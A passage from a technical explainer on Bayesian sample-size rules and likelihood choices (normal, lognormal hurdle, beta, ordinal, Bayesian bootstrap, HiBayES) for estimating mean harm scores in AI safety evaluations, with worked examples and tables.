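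Assurance and the MWOC are nearly the same rule. In their software manual, *Sample Size Calculations for Normal Means*, Joseph and Bélisle (2023) describe the MWOC level as the probability that the interval will be no longer than the target, which is assurance. The two can differ if the evaluator builds the MWOC set from the most probable data sets. That set may leave out improbable runs with very short intervals, and then it has to include runs with longer intervals to reach 90%.

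### One example, five answers

Suppose the scores are normal with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the evaluator guesses before collecting any scores that the SD is $s$. The target is a 95% interval of total length $0.2s$, or a half-width of $0.1s$.

The evaluator describes their uncertainty about $\sigma$ with a gamma distribution for the precision $1/\sigma^2$, with shape 2 and mean $1/s^2$. This prior carries about as much information about $\sigma$ as a pilot of five normal scores and puts 80% probability on an SD between $0.72s$ and $1.94s$. The prior on the mean score is so vague that it adds no information. Everything below follows from the fact that $4s^2/\sigma^2$ then has a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom.

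**Known variance.** If the evaluator were certain that $\sigma = s$, the margin-of-error formula would give $1.96^2 s^2/(0.1s)^2 = 384.1$, or **385** samples.

**ALC.** With several hundred scores, the data outweigh the prior and the interval's length is close to $2(1.96)\sigma/\sqrt n$. Its average over imaginary runs depends on the average SD, which the chi-square distribution gives as

$$E[\sigma] = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;s = 1.253\,s.$$

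Setting $2(1.96)(1.253s)/\sqrt n$ equal to $0.2s$ gives $n = 603.4$, or about **604**. The exact calculation adds about one more sample.

**ACC.** The interval is the run's average plus or minus $0.1s$, and the rule requires it to contain $\mu$ in 95% of imaginary runs. For a given $\sigma$, the error $\bar X - \mu$ is normal with SD $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Across imaginary runs $\sigma$ varies as well, and a normal variable divided by the square root of an independent chi-square over its degrees of freedom follows a t distribution. The error is therefore $s/\sqrt n$ times a t variable with four degrees of freedom. Such a variable stays within ±2.776 with probability 95%, so

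$$0.1s = \frac{2.776\,s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n = 27.76^2 = 770.9,$$

or **771** samples. For a gamma prior with shape $a$ and rate $b$ (so its mean is $a/b$), and a prior on the mean worth $n_0$ observations, Brus and colleagues give the general formula, which they credit to the statistician C. J. Adcock:

$$n = \frac{4b}{a\,l^2}\,t^2_{2a,\,0.975} - n_0.$$

With $a = 2$, $b = 2s^2$ and $n_0 = 0$, the formula reproduces 771. The software that accompanies Joseph and Bélisle's 1997 paper on normal means takes the same inputs and calculates the ACC exactly, without simulation. The example in its manual sets the length to 0.2, both gamma parameters to 2 and $n_0$ to 10. These settings match the present problem with $s = 1$ and ten prior observations, for which the formula gives 761.

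The interval meets the target when $2(1.96)\sigma/\sqrt n \le 0.2s$, which means $\sigma^2 \le n s^2/384.1$. A chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom falls below 1.064 with probability 10%, so $\sigma^2$ exceeds $4s^2/1.064 = 3.76s^2$ with probability 10%. For 90% assurance, the run must be large enough to meet the target when $\sigma^2 = 3.76s^2$, which takes 384.1 × 3.76, or about **1,445** samples.

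No finite $n$ satisfies the **WOC** for normal scores, because the rule covers every possible data set, and at any sample size the scores can by chance be spread out enough to make the interval longer than $0.2s$. *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Case-Control Studies* (M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson, 2006) reports the same problem with odds ratios and recommends the modified rule for such cases. With pass/fail scores, a finite sample size does satisfy the WOC, because the interval is widest when half the responses fail. For an interval of total length 0.1, that size is about 385, minus any prior observations. A continuous score with a fixed maximum also has a largest possible variance, but the normal model does not account for the maximum.

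The next table compares what each sample size achieves.

| Rule | Variance it plans for | Samples | Average length of a 95% interval | Average probability inside a 0.2*s* interval | Share of runs meeting the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known variance | 1.00 *s*² | 385 | 0.250 *s* | 87.9% | 41% |
| ALC | 1.57 *s*² | 604 | 0.200 *s* | 93.0% | 64% |
| ACC | 2.01 *s*² | 771 | 0.177 *s* | 95.0% | 74% |
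| 90% assurance | 3.76 *s*² | 1,445 | 0.129 *s* | 98.1% | 90% |
| WOC | unlimited | none | – | – | – |

### How uncertainty about the variance sets the order

Each sample size in the table is 384.1 times the variance that the rule effectively plans for, in units of $s^2$. The prior for the variance has a long upper tail, so the rules differ in how much weight they give to the chance that the scores vary far more than $s$ suggests. The ALC depends on the average SD, which large values raise only moderately. The ACC is stricter because it allows a total miss rate of only 5%, and high-variance runs account for most of the misses. Assurance at 90% must cover all but the worst tenth of cases, and the WOC must cover every case.

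*Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions* (M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson, 2008) also considers rules based on the median interval length, which would require only 458 samples in this example. Half of the runs would then produce intervals longer than the target, some of them much longer.

*Comparison of Bayesian sample size criteria* (Cao, Lee and Alber, 2009) shows that, for normal means, the ALC requires more samples than the ACC when the probability level is below a threshold, which doesn't depend on the target length. In this example the threshold is near 87%. For 80% intervals of the same length, the ALC gives 258 samples and the ACC 236, because an allowed miss rate of 20% leaves the ACC more room for low coverage in high-variance runs.

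The gap between the known-variance figure and the others depends partly on how the evaluator centres the prior. The prior here has a mean precision of $1/s^2$ but a mean variance of $2s^2$, because the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average. If the evaluator had kept the shape at 2 but set the mean variance to $s^2$, every Bayesian figure would halve, to 302 for the ALC, 386 for the ACC and 723 for 90% assurance. The ALC would then require fewer samples than the known-variance formula. The evaluator should therefore check the range of SDs the prior implies as well as the prior's mean.

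The shape of the gamma prior controls how sure the evaluator is about the precision. This table keeps the mean precision at $1/s^2$ and uses the same large-sample formulas, which are within about 2% of the exact answers.

| Shape of the prior | Worth this many normal scores | ALC | ACC | 90% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,207 | 1,852 | 3,647 |
| 2 | 5 | 604 | 771 | 1,445 |
| 10 | 21 | 416 | 436 | 618 |
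| 50 | 101 | 390 | 394 | 467 |

As the evaluator learns more about the variance, the sample sizes from all three rules approach 385. With less knowledge, they differ more. At a shape of 1/2 or below, the ALC has no finite sample size because the average SD is infinite. The ACC still has one (about 16,100 at a shape of 1/2) because it averages coverage, a probability that cannot fall below zero however widely the scores spread.

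The prior in the worked example carries as much information about the variance as five normal scores, but it takes about 2,240 responses to estimate the example score's variance equally well. An evaluator who collects 100 harm scores and enters them as a prior with a shape of 50 would claim far more certainty about the variance than the data support. The normal model also fits such scores badly, which is a reason to choose another.

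A sample size that meets a precision target on average can still miss it in many runs. Martin and Elster (2019), in *The variation of the posterior variance and Bayesian sample size determination*, compared sizing by the average posterior variance with a rule that also accounts for how much that variance differs between runs. Their rule required more samples and kept the posterior variance under its limit much more often. In the worked example, the average-variance rule gives 769 samples, and about a quarter of runs would have an interval that is too long. A rule that also uses the spread gives no finite sample size here, because the variance has infinite spread under a gamma prior with shape 2.

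Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give a good reason to prefer assurance. An investigator may gain little from an interval narrower than the target but strongly want to avoid a wider one. The same is true of most safety evaluations, where an interval too wide to support a decision may mean paying for a second run.

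### One prior to plan, another to report

The calculations so far use the same prior to generate hypothetical data and, in principle, to analyse them. An evaluator can instead use a **design prior** to generate the hypothetical runs and a separate **analysis prior** to combine with the real scores when computing the published interval.

Pan and Banerjee (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination*, explain why planning a study and analyzing its data may require different priors. Analysts often use a vague prior so that the data largely determine the result. In planning, however, a vague prior generates hypothetical models with absurd parameters. If the goal is to show that a mean lies on the right side of some limit, a very vague prior makes the true mean about equally likely to be far above or far below that limit, so the assurance cannot exceed 50% at any sample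 size.

A less extreme design prior has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator expects the mean harm to be 0.1 SDs below the permitted limit and will claim success when the posterior probability that the mean is below the limit exceeds 95%. If the expected mean were certain to be correct, 619 normal scores with a vague analysis prior would give an 80% chance of success. Now suppose the design prior is worth 100 observations, so the limit lies one prior SD from the expected mean. There is then a 16% chance that the true mean is above the limit, so the assurance can never exceed 84%, and reaching 80% takes about 11,300 scores. With a perfectly certain design prior and a perfectly vague analysis prior, Pan and Banerjee's formula becomes the ordinary frequentist power calculation.

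Targets for interval length avoid this limit, because for normal scores the length doesn't depend on the mean. But Joseph and Bélisle warn that the sample sizes from the fully Bayesian version hold only if the evaluator also uses the planning prior for the final inference. For other cases they provide a mixed Bayesian-likelihood version, which uses the prior to predict the data and then computes the interval from the data alone. Brus and colleagues suggest this version for people who trust old data enough to plan with it but not enough to use it in the reported results.

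Mixing up the two versions can make the sample too small. If an evaluator counts a predecessor model's scores as 400 prior observations on the mean, the ACC formula subtracts 400 and gives 371 samples. If a reviewer objects and the evaluator leaves the predecessor out of the analysis, an interval of the target length contains the mean with an average probability of only 87%.

Using separate design and analysis priors also suits situations where different people bear the risks. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, consider a manufacturer who must show a buyer that a product is reliable. The manufacturer bears the loss if the test fails, so the design prior contains the manufacturer's beliefs. The buyer has no reason to accept those beliefs, so the analysis prior can be sceptical, for example with only a 5% probability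 that the product meets the target. A developer testing its own model for an outside auditor is in much the same position. Its engineers may have good reasons to expect low harm scores, and they can use this knowledge to plan the run without building it into the published result.

### Sizing by simulation

Few models allow calculations as neat as the ones for normal scores. The general method is simulation, and it works for any model that the evaluator can both simulate and fit:

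1. Choose a candidate sample size $n$.
2. Draw a set of parameters from the design prior.
3. Simulate $n$ scores with those parameters.
4. Fit the analysis model, with the analysis prior, to the simulated scores.
5. Record the length of the 95% interval or, for the ACC, the largest posterior probability that an interval of length $l$ can hold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The average length gives the ALC, the average probability gives the ACC, and the share of intervals no longer than $l$ gives the assurance.
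7. Try other values of $n$ until the smallest one that meets the criterion is found.

The averages in step 6 should be unweighted. Brus and colleagues describe weighting each result by the probability density of its simulated parameters, but draws from the prior already appear in proportion to their density, so weighting would count the prior twice. M'Lan and colleagues use unweighted averages in their 2006 algorithm.

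It also helps to record whether each interval contains the mean of the distribution that generated its scores. If the design and analysis priors are the same, 95% of the intervals should contain it, and any deviation beyond simulation error means the code has a mistake. If the priors differ, the percentage estimates the probability that a reported interval contains the true mean under the planning assumptions.

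Simulating 1,000 imaginary runs at each of twelve candidate sizes requires 12,000 model fits. At ten seconds per fit, which is typical for a model without a closed-form posterior, the fits take about 33 hours on one processor core, though they can run in parallel. With a closed-form posterior, the simulation takes very little computing time.

The chosen $n$ has random error because it comes from simulation. An assurance of 90% estimated from 1,000 imaginary runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points. Near 1,445 samples in the worked example, each extra sample raises the assurance by only about 0.0115 points, so the error in $n$ is about 80 samples. With 10,000 imaginary runs, the error falls to about 26 samples. The sample size for the ALC is easier to estimate in this example, since 1,000 runs give an error of about 20 samples in 604.

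Other problems need far more simulation. M'Lan and colleagues found that length rules for odds ratios could require more than 40,000 simulated data sets, with as many posterior draws for each, before repeated calculations gave similar sample sizes. Interval lengths have no upper limit, so a few very long intervals can make the average unstable, whereas coverage probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Joseph and Bélisle's software defaults to 10,000 simulated points for the mixed ACC and 50,000 for the mixed MWOC, which depends on a tail percentile.

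Random error also interferes with the search in step 7. Analysts often search by repeatedly halving the range of candidate sizes. This works if larger runs always look better, but noise can make 620 samples look worse than 610. For pass/fail scores, M'Lan and colleagues recommend a plot instead. Interval length shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so one over the squared length is nearly linear in $n$. The analyst simulates a few sizes, fits a line and reads off the $n$ where it reaches $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the target length. The same line works for any target length.

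Quantities other than the scores can also be random in a run. In a study of a diagnostic test, nobody knows beforehand how many patients will have the disease, so Wilson and colleagues average the assurance over every possible number. The number of non-zero scores in a harm evaluation is also unknown beforehand, and the simulation accounts for this automatically if the model includes a probability of scoring zero.

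The assurance depends on the design prior and the model, however many runs the evaluator simulates. Manathunga and colleagues tested this with simulated epidemics, choosing the size of each survey round from the predictions of an epidemic model. When the model described the epidemic correctly, the calculated assurance was 97.4% and 97.0% of intervals met the target. After a change in the transmission rate that the model did not account for, the calculated assurance was still 96.0%, but only 89.4% of intervals met the target until the model had adjusted. A new jailbreak or a change in the tested model's behaviour could invalidate a design prior in the same way, and the simulation would not reveal it. Wilson and colleagues recommend comparing the real data with the prior predictive distribution afterwards. If the observed scores would have been very unlikely under that distribution, the calculated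 assurance is meaningless and the evaluator should judge the run by the interval it produced.

### Lindley's objection

Dennis Lindley, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, rejected this approach in 1997. As Manathunga and colleagues describe his argument, rules about the length and probability of intervals are not fully Bayesian because they set limits instead of weighing the value of better information against the cost of sampling. Lindley wanted the evaluator to measure both on the same scale and choose the $n$ with the highest expected utility. He also argued that the ALC could be incoherent, that is, its choices might not fit any consistent set of preferences.

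A simple cost function makes the disagreement concrete. Suppose an error in the estimated mean costs $K$ times its square, and each response costs $c$ to generate and judge. The expected total is about

$$\frac{K\,E[\sigma^2]}{n} + cn, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{K\,E[\sigma^2]}{c}}.$$

If judging a response becomes twice as expensive, the best $n$ falls by 29%, whereas a precision criterion gives the same answer at any price. The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost of error that a chosen sample size implies. In the worked example, where $E[\sigma^2] = 2s^2$, choosing 771 samples makes sense if an error of $0.1s$ costs as much as about 2,970 responses. With a prior of shape 50, the ACC gives 394 samples, and the implied cost of the same error is about 1,520 responses. Only the evaluator's knowledge of the variance has changed, not the stakes or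 the price of a response, so no single value of $K/c$ explains both choices. A utility calculation avoids this kind of inconsistency, though it may not be the incoherence that Lindley had in mind.

The usual argument for precision criteria is practical. Manathunga and colleagues point out that experts find it easier to state a tolerable interval length than a utility function, especially when nobody knows in advance how the information will be used. *Sample size and classification error for Bayesian change-point models* describes the full decision-theoretic approach as the preferred method but leaves utilities out because they depend too much on the application. *Closed form expressions for Bayesian sample size* describes rules based on credible sets as often reasonable when there is no loss function, but notes that worst-case versions tend to require too many samples.

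Lindley's position is stronger when the run serves one clear decision. Sadatsafavi and colleagues studied how many patients are needed to test a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. The decision is whether doctors should use the model. Their rule multiplies the expected gain from a better-informed decision by the number of times people will make that decision, then subtracts the cost of recruiting patients. In their case study, this value-of-information analysis required considerably fewer patients than precisely estimating the model's calibration did. The same could happen when an evaluator must decide whether an AI model's average harm is below a release limit. If the mean is probably far below the limit, a rough estimate is enough, but a precision criterion would require the same narrow interval as for a model near the limit.

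Safety evaluators may struggle to put a number on harm, and many runs serve several readers with different decisions to make. In these cases, a target for interval length with 90% assurance is a reasonable default, provided someone also works out how bad an error would have to be to justify the sample size. In the worked example, 1,445 samples would make sense if an error of $0.1s$ were as bad as having to collect about 10,400 responses. An evaluator who finds that figure absurd has reason to choose a wider interval or a lower assurance.

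## Which Bayesian model suits a skewed or heavy-tailed score?

The Bayesian sample sizes so far assume normal scores. Harm scores that are mostly zero need a different likelihood, the distribution the scores are assumed to come from. The likelihood affects both the width of the credible interval and the quantity it describes, so a poor choice can give a small sample size for the wrong quantity. Much of the Bayesian work on harmful behaviour avoids this problem by using pass/fail labels. For example, *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often models refuse adversarial prompts, using a binomial likelihood and a beta prior for each prompt.

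### Student-t: a precise estimate of the wrong quantity

The Student-t distribution looks like a normal curve with heavier tails, and analysts often choose it for data with outliers. Its parameters are a location (its centre), a scale $\omega$ and the degrees of freedom $\nu$. A lower $\nu$ means heavier tails, and the tail shape is $\xi = 1/\nu$.

The Student-t model, with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and scale $\omega$, works well when extreme scores are equally common on both sides, as they might be for the difference between two models' scores. The location then equals the mean if $\nu$ is above 1. In large samples the estimated location has variance $\omega^2(\nu+3)/((\nu+1)n)$, while the ordinary average has variance $\omega^2\nu/((\nu-2)n)$. At $\nu = 3$ the estimated location has half the variance of the average, so the model needs half as many samples for the same precision.

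Harm scores have extremes on one side only. Suppose the harmless 95% of responses in the example scattered around zero with an SD of 0.01, instead of scoring exactly zero. A Student-t model would treat the other 5% as outliers. With 1,000 responses, it would estimate the location at about zero, with a 95% interval of less than ±0.001. The true mean, 0.0824, is more than 80 times that interval's half-width away. A handful of responses would meet a precision criterion, because even those would estimate the location to within 0.0165.

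The model fails when the data contain exact zeros. When $\omega$ is tiny, each zero multiplies the likelihood by a factor proportional to $1/\omega$, and each non-zero score multiplies it by a factor proportional to $\omega^\nu$. The example score has 19 zeros for every non-zero score, so for any $\nu$ below 19 the likelihood grows without limit as $\omega$ shrinks. Software will then either fail to converge or report a location of zero with almost no uncertainty.

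The median has the same defect as an estimand. Arawjo reports means partly because they capture tail behaviour that medians hide.

### Modelling how often and how badly

A two-part model keeps the mean as the estimand. One part describes the probability $p$ that a score is non-zero, usually with a beta prior. The other describes the size of the non-zero scores, which is often called the severity. The mean is the product:

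$$E[X] = p \cdot E[X \mid X>0].$$

In his statistics lecture slides, Richard McElreath (2015) classes such "hurdle" models as mixtures, along with zero-inflated models, in which the severity distribution can also produce zeros. The two kinds of model are equivalent if the severity distribution produces only positive values.

The lognormal and the gamma are common choices for severity. A lognormal with log-mean $\lambda$ and log-scale variance $\tau^2$ has mean $e^{\lambda+\tau^2/2}$. A gamma has a shape $\alpha$, which sets its skewness to $2/\sqrt\alpha$, and a scale parameter. The gamma's tail is roughly exponential, so it suits scores whose largest values are not far above the rest.

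To a first approximation, a relative margin $r$ requires

$$n = \frac{z^2}{r^2}\cdot\frac{(1-p)+V}{p},$$

where $V$ is the relative variance that each non-zero score contributes to the estimated severity. For the lognormal, $V = \tau^2+\tau^4/2$, and for the gamma, $V = 1/\alpha$. The ordinary average uses the squared ratio of SD to mean among the non-zero scores, which is $e^{\tau^2}-1$ if they are lognormal. The table applies each option to the example score with a 20% margin, and to a version with a log-scale SD of 1.5.

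| Severity model | Samples, log-scale SD 1 | Samples, log-scale SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary average) | 5,126 | 18,100 |
| lognormal | 4,706 | 11,000 |
| gamma | 3,510 | 5,300 |

The lognormal model saves 8% in the first case and 39% in the second because it estimates the rare extreme scores from the ordinary ones. This is valid here because the non-zero scores are lognormal. The gamma figures are too low because the gamma's tail is too light for these data. In the first case, the gamma model's nominal 95% intervals are about 17% too narrow and contain the true mean only about 90% of the time.

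Wrongly assuming a lognormal can be worse, because it can bias the estimate itself. If the non-zero scores follow an exponential distribution, a lognormal fit overstates their mean by 28%, however large the run is. If their tail is heavier than a lognormal's, the fit will usually understate the mean. A gamma model fitted by maximum likelihood always reproduces the observed average, so if the model is wrong, the error is in the width of the interval.

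The two-part model also makes a pilot more useful. In a pilot of 500 responses, the raw variance has a relative standard error of 150%. About 25 of those responses have non-zero scores, which estimate $\tau^2$ with a relative standard error of about 29%. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the lognormal plan requires about 3,700 samples, and if it is one standard error too high, about 5,900. That range is manageable if the lognormal is right, but 25 scores are too few to check its tail.

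### When the average score has no posterior mean

The lognormal model has a trap that depends on the prior. Suppose a run has $k$ non-zero scores whose logarithms average $\bar y$, and the prior on $\lambda$ is flat. If the evaluator knew $\tau^2$, the posterior mean of the average severity would be

$$\exp\!\left(\bar y + \frac{\tau^2}{2} + \frac{\tau^2}{2k}\right).$$

Since $\tau^2$ is unknown, the evaluator has to average this expression over the posterior for $\tau^2$. Under the usual inverse-gamma prior, the posterior density falls like a power of $\tau^2$ while the expression grows exponentially, so the average is infinite. More data makes the density fall faster, but still like a power of $\tau^2$, so the average remains infinite for any finite run.

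*Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss* (Fabrizi and Trivisano, 2012) confirms that many popular variance priors leave the posterior with no finite moments. Their earlier working paper, *Hierarchical Bayes Analysis of the Log-normal Distribution Under Quadratic Loss Function* (2011), derives the exact condition. For large $\tau^2$, the prior must fall like $e^{-\gamma^2\tau^2/2}$, with $\gamma^2 > 1 + 1/k$ for a finite posterior mean and $\gamma^2 > 2 + 4/k$ for a finite posterior variance. The inverse-gamma prior has $\gamma = 0$ and fails, as does a flat prior on $\tau$.

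An evaluator might not notice the infinite mean. With 25 non-zero scores, a log-scale variance of 1 and a vague prior, the mean is infinite only for values of $\tau^2$ above about 24, which have a posterior probability of less than one in a trillion. A simulation would never draw one, so the mean it reports would look stable. With five non-zero scores, the threshold drops to about 4.2 and the posterior probability of exceeding it is about 8%, so the mean varies widely between simulations. A run of 100 responses on the example score has five non-zero scores on average, so small candidate runs in a sample-size search are the most likely to have this problem.

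Credible intervals still exist, because they depend on percentiles. But the average length criterion fails under an inverse-gamma design prior, because a few imaginary runs with a huge $\tau^2$ have intervals so long that the average length is infinite. A simulation will always return a finite average, but that average tends to climb as the evaluator adds imaginary runs. Criteria based on the average posterior variance fail as well. The average coverage criterion, assurance and the median interval length still work, because a few enormous intervals barely affect them.

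An evaluator who wants to use averages needs a prior with a lighter tail. Fabrizi and Trivisano propose the generalized inverse Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

$$(\tau^2)^{a-1}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\left(\delta^2/\tau^2+\gamma^2\tau^2\right)\right),$$

where $a$ and $\delta$ control its shape near zero and $\gamma$ controls the upper tail. If the prior on the log-mean is normal and the same priors serve for planning and analysis, this also rescues the average length criterion. A 95% interval for a non-negative quantity need never be longer than 20 times its posterior mean, so the average length is finite whenever the prior mean is. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2016), in *Bayesian Conditional Mean Estimation in Log-Normal Linear Regression Models*, extend the remedy to regressions, where the mean score could depend on the type of prompt. The mathematical software catalogue that hosts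 the MaRDI portal's *BayesLN* entry lists a package that implements this prior.

The lighter tail requires the evaluator to make an assumption about $\tau^2$ in advance, and a wrong one can make the estimate less accurate. Fabrizi and Trivisano tested this with 100,000 simulated data sets per setting. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, as a percentage of the true mean) with 101 lognormal scores, which an evaluator would get from about 2,000 responses on the example score. The "strong" prior is the most concentrated one their method allows, and the "moderate" one uses half that setting.

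| Prior guess of τ² | Strong, true τ² = 1 | Strong, true τ² = 5 | Moderate, true τ² = 1 | Moderate, true τ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the truth | 15% | 56% | 12% | 37% |
| correct | 10% | 26% | 12% | 35% |
| twice the truth | 27% | 363% | 12% | 43% |

With no guess, the errors were 12% and 36%. A strong prior therefore helps little if it is right and can greatly increase the error if it is wrong. Fabrizi and Trivisano's default prior also puts most of its weight near zero, which made the estimate 15% too low on average when $\tau^2$ was 5. They accept this bias because it reduces the mean squared error, but for a harm score, underestimating is the more dangerous error. An evaluator who mainly needs an interval could keep a conventional prior, report the posterior median and use assurance to plan the sample size.

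### Scores with a minimum and a maximum

A toxicity score between 0 and 1 cannot follow a lognormal exactly. The beta distribution covers that range, and an analyst can describe it by a mean $b$ and a precision $\phi$, which gives a variance of $b(1-b)/(\phi+1)$. The beta is continuous, so it has no room for a pile of exact zeros or ones. A common solution adds a probability $\pi_0$ of scoring exactly 0 and a probability $\pi_1$ of scoring exactly 1. The mean is then

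$$E[X] = \pi_1 + (1-\pi_0-\pi_1)\,b.$$

Suppose 90% of responses score 0, 2% score 1, and the rest follow a beta distribution with mean 0.3 and precision 4. The overall mean is then 0.044 and the variance is 0.0286. Estimating the mean to within 20% takes about 1,420 samples, compared with 2,087 from the proportion formula. The 2% of responses that score 1 account for about two-thirds of the average squared score, so the evaluator's prior for $\pi_1$, the probability of a score of 1, matters more than the details of the beta. All moments are finite because every score is between 0 and 1.

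Estimating $\pi_0$, $\pi_1$ and $b$ separately for each group of prompts soon requires many parameters. Ordered beta regression links these parameters, so that a more dangerous type of prompt raises both the mean of the scores between the limits and the probability of a score of 1. *Ordered Beta Regression Models with 'brms'* (2025), the manual for a package that fits the model, recommends it for continuous quantities with upper and lower bounds, such as survey slider responses.

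### Rubric ratings

Judges often grade on a short scale, such as 0 to 5. McElreath points out that these categories have a defined order but unknown distances between them, so a step from 4 to 5 may represent far more harm than a step from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 95% of responses score 0 and that the ratings 1 to 5 have shares of 2%, 1%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. If the ratings are averaged as they are, the mean is 0.115, and estimating it with a 20% margin takes about 2,480 samples. If each step above 1 doubles the harm, so the ratings count as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same margin takes about 4,270. The evaluator has to set the value of each rating before choosing $n$.

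Ordered logistic regression is the usual model for such data. It places each response on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cut-off points that divide the scale into ratings. For a single group of responses, the cut-offs can reproduce any set of rating shares, so the model needs about as many samples as the ordinary average does. It becomes useful when groups or judges share cut-offs, because the difference in harshness between two judges is then a single number.

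Another option estimates the share of each category directly. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a Dirichlet prior, the extension of the beta to more than two categories. The default adds one imaginary response in every category for every question. If a question gets $N$ responses on a scale with $C+1$ categories, and $c_j$ of them land in category $j$, which counts as $w_j$, the estimate is

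$$\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_j+1)}{N+C+1}.$$

The formula also has a closed-form variance, so it needs no simulation. But the imaginary responses make the estimate far too high when harms are rare. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts ten times each and every response scores 0 on a 0-to-5 scale. The prior adds one imaginary response at each of the six ratings to every prompt, so the estimated mean is 15/16, or 0.94, with a 95% interval from about 0.86 to 1.01. Adding prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Bringing the estimate below 0.01 takes about 1,500 responses per prompt. If the prior instead counted as a single response, with 95% of its weight on 0 and 1% on each other rating, ten responses per prompt would give an estimate of 0.014.

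Hariri and colleagues use the formula mainly to rank models, and there the default prior is harmless. They prove that it gives exactly the same ranking as the plain average. Their tests reflect this purpose:

- In one simulation, 11 artificial models answered 30 questions up to 80 times with known success rates.
- They also tested up to 20 real models on four sets of competition maths problems, with 80 attempts per question. On two of these sets, the ranking settled after about 44 and 27 attempts on average, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of Pass@k, a metric that counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds.
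- For non-binary scores, they sorted the maths answers into categories using correctness, formatting and a reward model's confidence. The same model came first under every scheme they selected, while the order in the middle depended on the scheme.

These results favour averaging rather than Pass@k. They provide little evidence about harm scores, because the rubric experiment has no known true values to check the intervals against.

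### The Bayesian bootstrap

An evaluator who distrusts every distribution above can use the Bayesian bootstrap, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It gives the observed scores random weights that sum to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, and computes the weighted average. Thousands of repetitions give a posterior distribution for the mean. The centre of that distribution is the ordinary average, and its variance is

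$$\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}{n(n+1)}.$$

This is almost exactly the squared standard error, so the method needs about as many samples as the margin-of-error formula gives, which is 5,126 for the example score with a 20% margin. It works with any score and always estimates the mean.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, the Bayesian bootstrap assumes that no score exists beyond those in the run, so its interval is too narrow when the run misses the extreme scores. For bounded scores, Gaffke's interval corrects this by adding one imaginary score at the maximum possible value to the same calculation. For unbounded scores, inferring anything about values the run has not sampled requires a model of the tail.

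### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes the best-known Bayesian software for AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of multilevel regression models, which estimate every benchmark, topic and task together and pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data. The evaluator chooses the likelihood, and the paper's examples are the normal, binomial and Poisson.

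All three demonstrations in the paper use pass/fail data. One tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, and another compared it with GPT-4o on the same benchmarks. The last analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most GAIA tasks, an AI model either always or never succeeded, which a binomial model with a common success rate cannot reproduce. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, had better estimated predictive accuracy on new data.

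That comparison supports choosing the likelihood by its fit, and the same check would help with harm scores. The demonstrations don't show how often the credible intervals contain the true average, because nobody knows it for real benchmarks. They also don't test a skewed continuous score. The objections to the normal model would also apply to a normal likelihood in HiBayES, and pulling groups towards the average could hide one prompt category that causes most of the harm.

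Later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score Analysis* applied ordered logistic models to skewed ratings from 0 to 10. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of ending runs early, fitted HiBayES models to ordinal and continuous scores to compare shortened runs with full runs of 2,000 trials. Its main analysis used a normal model for the differences between the shortened and full versions of each run, and these differences are probably far less skewed than raw harm scores. HiBayES is unfinished, and the institute's *Getting Started* guide warns users to expect bugs and changes.

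### Priors from earlier models

When a small run produces few scores in the tail, results from the model's predecessor can supply the missing information. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using experience with models from the same family or developer to set a plausible range, and checking what data the prior implies before fitting. They also propose using the posterior from each evaluation as the prior for the next. They usually choose a weakly informative prior that new data can easily override.

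Hariri and colleagues simulated updates to eight artificial models by slightly changing each one's success rates, and repeated this 50,000 times. The updates changed the ranking in about 86% of cases. Adding a few old trials per question improved the estimated ranking when there were few new trials. Adding 16 old trials per question also helped at first, but once more new trials came in, the ranking was worse than with a uniform prior because the old results still outweighed the new ones.

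The same thing can happen to a harm rate. Suppose 25 of 500 responses from the old model (5%) scored above zero, and the new model's true rate is 10%. A new run of 500 gives 50 non-zero scores. If the old responses count in full, the posterior combines 75 non-zero scores out of 1,000, and its interval runs from 5.9% to 9.1%. This interval excludes the true rate, but it is narrower than the interval from the new run alone (±1.6 points compared with ±2.6), so selecting for precision would favor it. If the old data count as only 50 responses, the interval runs from 7.1% to 12.0% and contains the true rate.

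Here the evaluator could have spotted the conflict, because the old data predict about 25 non-zero scores in the new run and 50 is 3.6 SDs higher. A change in severity is much harder to see. If the new model still scores above zero in 5% of responses but the median of those scores rises from 1 to 1.5, its mean harm rises by half. With 25 non-zero scores in each run, the average logarithm shifts by only about 1.4 SDs, too little to raise concern. The prior on severity therefore deserves a heavier discount than the prior on frequency. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical methods for language research, advises analysts to state and justify their priors. For a harm score, the justification should also include the result without the old data.

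## How should a budget be split between prompts, repeated responses and judges?

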